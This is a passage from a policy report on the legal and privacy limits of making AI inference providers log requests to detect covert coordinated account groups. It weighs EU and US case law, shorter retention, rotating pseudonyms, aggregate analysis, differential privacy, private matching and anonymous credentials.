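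All of these depend on further safeguards, including a time limit. An inference provider probably isn't legally a communications company, so the rulings don't bind it directly. But the rulings rest on the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter, and a court would probably apply similar reasoning to a logging duty for AI. Detecting concealed coordination would then be hard to use as a justification for logging, because such coordination generally isn't a crime in itself, let alone a serious one.

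The test may soon become less strict. In September 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court, proposed in a non-binding opinion letting member states require general retention of traffic and location data for a wider range of purposes. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), his main condition is a "genuinely watertight separation" of the different kinds of data for the whole retention period. He found that Belgium's retention law did not meet this condition.

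A search for covert groups would have difficulty meeting even this more permissive test. In the earlier example, requiring accounts to share a rare client program as well as their hours cut 29,000 chance pairs to 29. Watertight separation is meant to prevent analysts from combining records in this way. A provider could store request times separately from network prefixes, but analysts would then lose much of their ability to distinguish a hidden group from coincidence.

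The European Commission has been considering a new retention law. It planned to finish an impact assessment in early 2026 and perhaps propose a law by mid-year, but the assessment was still unpublished in July, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). Mildebrath and González Vidal add that a proposal had become less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations.

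### Does a compute threshold make the duty targeted?

The threshold targets the logging duty at some operators, since most are exempt, but it does not target particular users, because the size of a customer's provider is no evidence about the customer. European courts look at whether the law limits retention to people, places or periods connected with the crime. Every customer of a provider above the threshold would be in the log, and in the running example 9,999 in 10,000 of them have nothing to do with the hidden group.

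Belgium's experience suggests that courts should look at a criterion's practical effect as well as how it is described. Belgian law limits some data retention to selected geographical areas. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, object that these areas cover almost the entire country. They work for digital rights organisations that oppose such laws, and Belgium's Constitutional Court upheld the geographical rules. A compute threshold could similarly cover most of the population if most people used a few large providers.

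Mildebrath and González Vidal describe a narrower duty called "quick freeze", in which an authority orders a company to preserve particular records it already holds for business reasons. Applied to inference, a provider would keep its ordinary security logs for 30 days, and an authority could freeze the records of a suspicious cluster for longer. This is much closer to targeted retention, since the order would name perhaps 1,000 accounts. However, it would not cover activity from more than 30 days before the order. Member states raise the same objection to quick freeze for phone records, because companies keep different data for different lengths of time.

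### US constitutional limits

In the United States, the main question has been when the government may see records that a company already keeps. The Supreme Court long held that people have no constitutional privacy interest in information they voluntarily give to a business, such as a bank. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited that rule. Investigators had obtained 127 days of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had used, with 12,898 location points. The Court held that obtaining seven days or more of such records was a search that generally requires a warrant, because the records reveal so much about a person's life and people have little real choice about carrying a phone.

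The majority in *Carpenter* called its decision narrow and did not extend it to business records in general. An edge log resembles the records in that case in one respect, because the serving site gives the customer's approximate location. An average customer of the invented provider would leave about 3,060 location points in 180 days. But the provider has only 100 sites in a whole country, so each point would show the customer's region rather than their street, and a court might well treat these logs differently. A telecom company with thousands of edge sites would produce logs much closer to the phone records.

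*Carpenter* limits searches by the government, so it would not have prevented the orders in the newspapers' lawsuit. It also does not forbid a law that makes companies create records. The Supreme Court upheld such a duty for banks in 1974. In 2015 it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. It left the duty to keep the registers in place. A US logging rule for inference would therefore probably survive more easily than a European one, if authorities had to go through a court or a similar body to see the logs.

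### The case for monitoring, and the dispute over private devices

The privacy objections have to be weighed against the consequences of keeping no logs. Covert groups would mostly escape detection, and their victims may be other customers whose accounts or payment cards they have stolen. A law could also limit who can access the logs, how long they are kept and how they are reused, limits that are missing from the large providers' voluntary record-keeping. Ansari observes that the legal framework for monitoring inference is less developed than the technology, which is a reason for clear rules as well as caution.

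It is much harder to show that compulsory retention works. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that police forces surveyed for the Commission in 2020 couldn't say in how many cases retained data had been decisive. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that such data can be important for law enforcement, while acknowledging that no empirical data proved it. A 2026 study of 11 EU countries between 2000 and 2019 found that crime fell after governments introduced retention, but only after at least a year. The study attributed the fall to people's sense of being watched, not to more arrests. If that is right, feeling watched could also discourage lawful behaviour, such as asking a chatbot about an illness or a protest.

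The objections are strongest when monitoring reaches private devices. The dispute so far has mostly been about images of child sexual abuse. In 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to its cloud storage against a list of known abuse images. Apple would have learned nothing about an account until it had about 30 matches, when a person would have checked them. The company paused the plan within weeks and dropped it in 2022.

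Supporters of such scanning argue that encryption leaves no other place to detect the material, that its circulation harms children, and that a well-designed system reveals nothing about people who have no matching material. Critics reply that a government could have other material added to the list, and that users can't check what is on it. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues made this argument in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) and warned that scanning software gives attackers a new way into the device.

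The EU has so far let companies scan messages instead of requiring them to. In June, Euronews' *EU countries move to revive temporary message-scanning regime, but it could backfire* (2026) reported on an attempt to restore a temporary regime for messaging services. In July, the Council approved rules that let companies resume voluntary detection, according to EUbusiness' *EU Council renews interim measure to detect child sexual abuse online* (2026).

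Scanning devices is harder to justify for detecting covert coordination than for detecting abuse images. A phone can compare a photo with a list of known abuse images, but no such list exists for coordinated requests. Scanning every device would also intrude on many people without providing the comparison between accounts that the group test requires.

### Shorter retention

Keeping records for less time reduces what a thief or a court can obtain. The hypothetical provider would hold about 5.2 billion records at any time if it kept them for 30 days, and 31 billion if it kept them for 180. But shorter retention also makes a group that works slowly and carefully much harder to find.

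Suppose two hidden accounts are each active in 20 of each week's 1,000 ten-minute windows, and their controller makes them share one more window a week than they would by chance. After 30 days they will have shared about 6 windows, compared with 1.7 by chance, but more than 300 billion unrelated pairs among the 10 million accounts would have shared at least as many. After 180 days they will have shared about 36 windows, compared with about 10 by chance, and only several thousand unrelated pairs would match or exceed that total. A second trait could then separate the hidden pair from most of the others.

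A provider could delete the full records after 30 days and keep only each account's list of active windows for longer. That would preserve this test while discarding the networks, sites, models and token counts. But the list would still reveal people's sleep and working hours, and a preservation order could prevent its deletion.

### Rotating pseudonyms

Ellis and Lin recommend identifiers that change regularly, so that nobody can connect a person's actions over a long period. Each night, the invented provider could replace the secret key behind its account codes and destroy the old one. A stolen log would then contain millions of separate one-day records instead of long personal histories. However, Ellis and Lin's results suggest that someone could still match some people's records across days by their habits.

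The change also removes the repetition on which the group test depends. One day contains about 143 ten-minute windows, and an account that is active in 20 windows a week is active in about three of them. The number of ways to choose three windows is

$$\binom{143}{3} = \frac{143 \times 142 \times 141}{6} = 477{,}191$$

If accounts choose at random, about 21 of the 10 million will have any given combination. About 105 million unrelated pairs will match perfectly on the same day, so a perfect match between two accounts is weak evidence. But over a week with stable codes, fewer than one unrelated pair would share 11 or more of 20 windows.

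How much this matters depends on the size of the group. If 1,000 hidden accounts followed the same schedule, one combination would have about 1,021 accounts instead of 21, and the provider would notice at once. A group of 20 would raise the number only from 21 to 41, and about 30 other combinations would reach 41 by chance.

A two-stage search could recover some of the lost ability. An independent body would hold the daily keys for a few weeks, and the provider would ask it to connect codes across days only for the combinations that stood out. In this example, it would connect codes for about 1,400 accounts a day instead of 10 million. The hidden group would stay together on the following days while the innocent accounts scattered. In practice, many more combinations would stand out because real people share working hours. The keys would also be a target for thieves and courts.

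### Scoring on the device

A device or its software could calculate a score from the user's activity and send only that score to the provider. For example, the provider might learn that a client's request rate had risen sharply without receiving the times of its requests. This works best for detecting changes in one client's behaviour, such as those that follow account theft.

Scoring activity on the user's own device is a poor way to find groups, because each device would have to send out a description of its activity for comparison. That description must be detailed enough to tell unrelated users apart, but more detail reveals more about the user. The owner could also alter the score, as with any log on a private device. Scoring could work better at an edge site that the provider controls. Each site could summarise its records and delete the originals within hours, leaving less at the central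 office to steal. The summaries would still need stable account codes.

### Aggregate analysis

Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, finds patterns across many conversations while limiting what its staff see. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The system then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the rest for any remaining private details.

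Some evidence suggests that this approach can find coordination. Anthropic reported that Clio revealed a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation clearly broke the rules, but together they did, and Anthropic removed the accounts. In a separate test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the correct topics about 94 percent of the time, although this measured its summaries, not its ability to find covert groups.

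Clio needs the content of conversations, so an operator with a metadata-only log can't use it. Its minimum group size protects small covert groups as well as private individuals. To suspend a network, staff have to trace the group back to its accounts. Aggregate analysis therefore reduces how many people see personal data and how often they see it, but the provider still has to hold the data.

### Differential privacy

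Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one account. The provider adds random noise to the result. A calculation $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two logs $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one account's records, and for any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

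Suppose 40 accounts used a site during a ten-minute window, and the count would have been 39 without one particular customer. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the provider adds noise, typically about 3 in either direction, and publishes, say, 42. Since $e^{0.5}$ is about 1.65, this figure is at most 1.65 times as likely with the customer as without. Someone who had put the chance that the customer was active at 50 percent could therefore raise that estimate to at most 62 percent.

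The guarantee weakens with each further result the provider publishes. If it published all 1,000 windows in this way, a customer who was active in 20 of them would have a total $\varepsilon$ of 10, and the limit would rise from 1.65 to about 22,000. To keep the total at 0.5, the provider would need 20 times as much noise, typically about 57 accounts in either direction.

Large surges would remain visible: if 10,000 accounts are normally active at 4 a.m. and a hidden group adds 1,000, noise of 57 hardly obscures the increase. But the published count wouldn't identify the accounts involved. A differentially private calculation can't produce a reliable list of suspects, because whether an account appears on the list depends mainly on that account's own records. The method suits public statistics and research on normal traffic, and could help outsiders check a detector's error rates, but it can't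 replace the search that links accounts.

### Private matching between operators

Two providers may want to know whether the same payment cards appear among their suspicious accounts, without showing each other the rest. Simply exchanging hashes isn't safe when there are few possible values. There are only about 16.8 million network prefixes of the kind in the log, for instance, so a laptop could hash all of them and look up the originals. Private set intersection avoids this. In one common version:

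1. Provider A chooses a secret number $a$, and provider B chooses a secret number $b$.
2. A turns each card code $x$ into a number $H(x)$, raises it to the power $a$ and sends the result to B. B does the same with its own codes and $b$.
3. Each provider raises the numbers it receives to the power of its own secret. (The arithmetic takes place in a mathematical group in which nobody can practically work out the secret from the results.)
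4. The providers compare the final numbers. A card that both hold gives the same number on both sides, because

$$(H(x)^a)^b = (H(x)^b)^a$$

Related methods already let browsers and phones check whether a password appears in a leaked list without revealing the password. There seems to be no published test on covert AI accounts, though.

The method's main limitation for detection is that it finds only identical values. A group that uses a different card with each provider will escape. Behaviour is even harder to match, because two lists of active windows that differ in one entry produce completely different numbers. The providers could match looser descriptions, but more innocent accounts would then share them. A dishonest provider could also add guessed values to its list to find out whether a rival serves a particular customer, so the rules would have to limit the length of the lists and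 allow audits of them.

### Anonymous credentials with rate limits

A provider could also make large covert groups harder to run instead of trying to recognise them. An issuer, such as a bank or a phone manufacturer, would check that an applicant is a real person and sign a daily supply of digital tokens for them. The issuer would use a blind signature, which lets it sign a token without seeing the token's number. The person would spend one token with each request. The provider could check that the token was genuine and unused, but neither the provider nor the issuer could tell who had spent it or whether two tokens came from the same person.

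With a limit of 50 tokens a day, a party sending the hidden group's 17,000 daily requests would need the credentials of 340 people. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day at its peak, which would have required the credentials of about 60,000 people. The limit would be less effective if people sold or lent their credentials, or if a careless issuer gave one person several. A limit of 50 would also be far too low for most businesses, which would need ordinary accounts under their own names.

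The tokens would make most of the methods in the earlier sections useless, because nobody can fingerprint a history or measure similarity without linking requests. The provider also couldn't suspend a misbehaving user unless the credential allowed a ban without revealing a name, which requires more complicated cryptography. A provider would have to choose between limiting each person in advance and linking accounts afterwards, though it could offer anonymous access for light use and require a linkable account for heavy use.

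### Services built to keep no user logs

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for the company's devices, is designed to prevent the logging of individual users, according to Apple's 2024 description. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running publicly listed software can read it. Another company relays the request, which hides the sender's internet address from Apple. Blind signatures prove that the sender is authorised to use the service without revealing who the sender is. The server deletes the data after it answers, and it has no general-purpose logging system. Only a fixed set of measurements, in a format outsiders can inspect, may leave the server.

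Under a logging duty, Apple's servers could record the model, the time and the number of tokens, but they would have no account code or useful network prefix. The group test needs the account code and, ideally, the prefix. A rule requiring these fields would in effect ban Apple's design. The same conflict arises in the debate on data retention by communications companies, where TechNadu's *EU Prepares Wider Data Retention Rules, VPN Providers Could Be Affected* warns that services that promise to keep no logs could become illegal.

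Attested totals could resolve part of the conflict. The publicly listed software would count requests and tokens, and the server would sign the totals each hour with a key protected by its hardware. A regulator could then check whether the operator was above a threshold and how fast its use was growing, without any record of individuals existing. However, totals can't reveal a small covert group. The 1,000 hidden accounts send only 0.01 percent of the invented provider's requests, too few to distinguish from ordinary daily variation.

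A more ambitious version would run the group test inside the protected hardware. The approved software would keep short, encrypted histories and release only clusters that passed a strict test. Staff couldn't read the rest, and everyone could inspect the rules. But the software would need a stable code for each account, which Apple's design deliberately withholds, so the service would still have a log, even if nobody could normally open it. A court might order the company to change the software, but users could see that it had changed. As with attested logs, the protection would be weakest at small edge sites.

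A regulator that wanted to preserve such services could exempt them from linking accounts and instead require attested totals and a daily request limit for each anonymous credential. A party with 20 credentials could still run a small covert campaign with no risk that the provider would link them. At 50 requests a day per credential, it could send 1,000 requests a day, about as many as 59 average customers of the invented provider.
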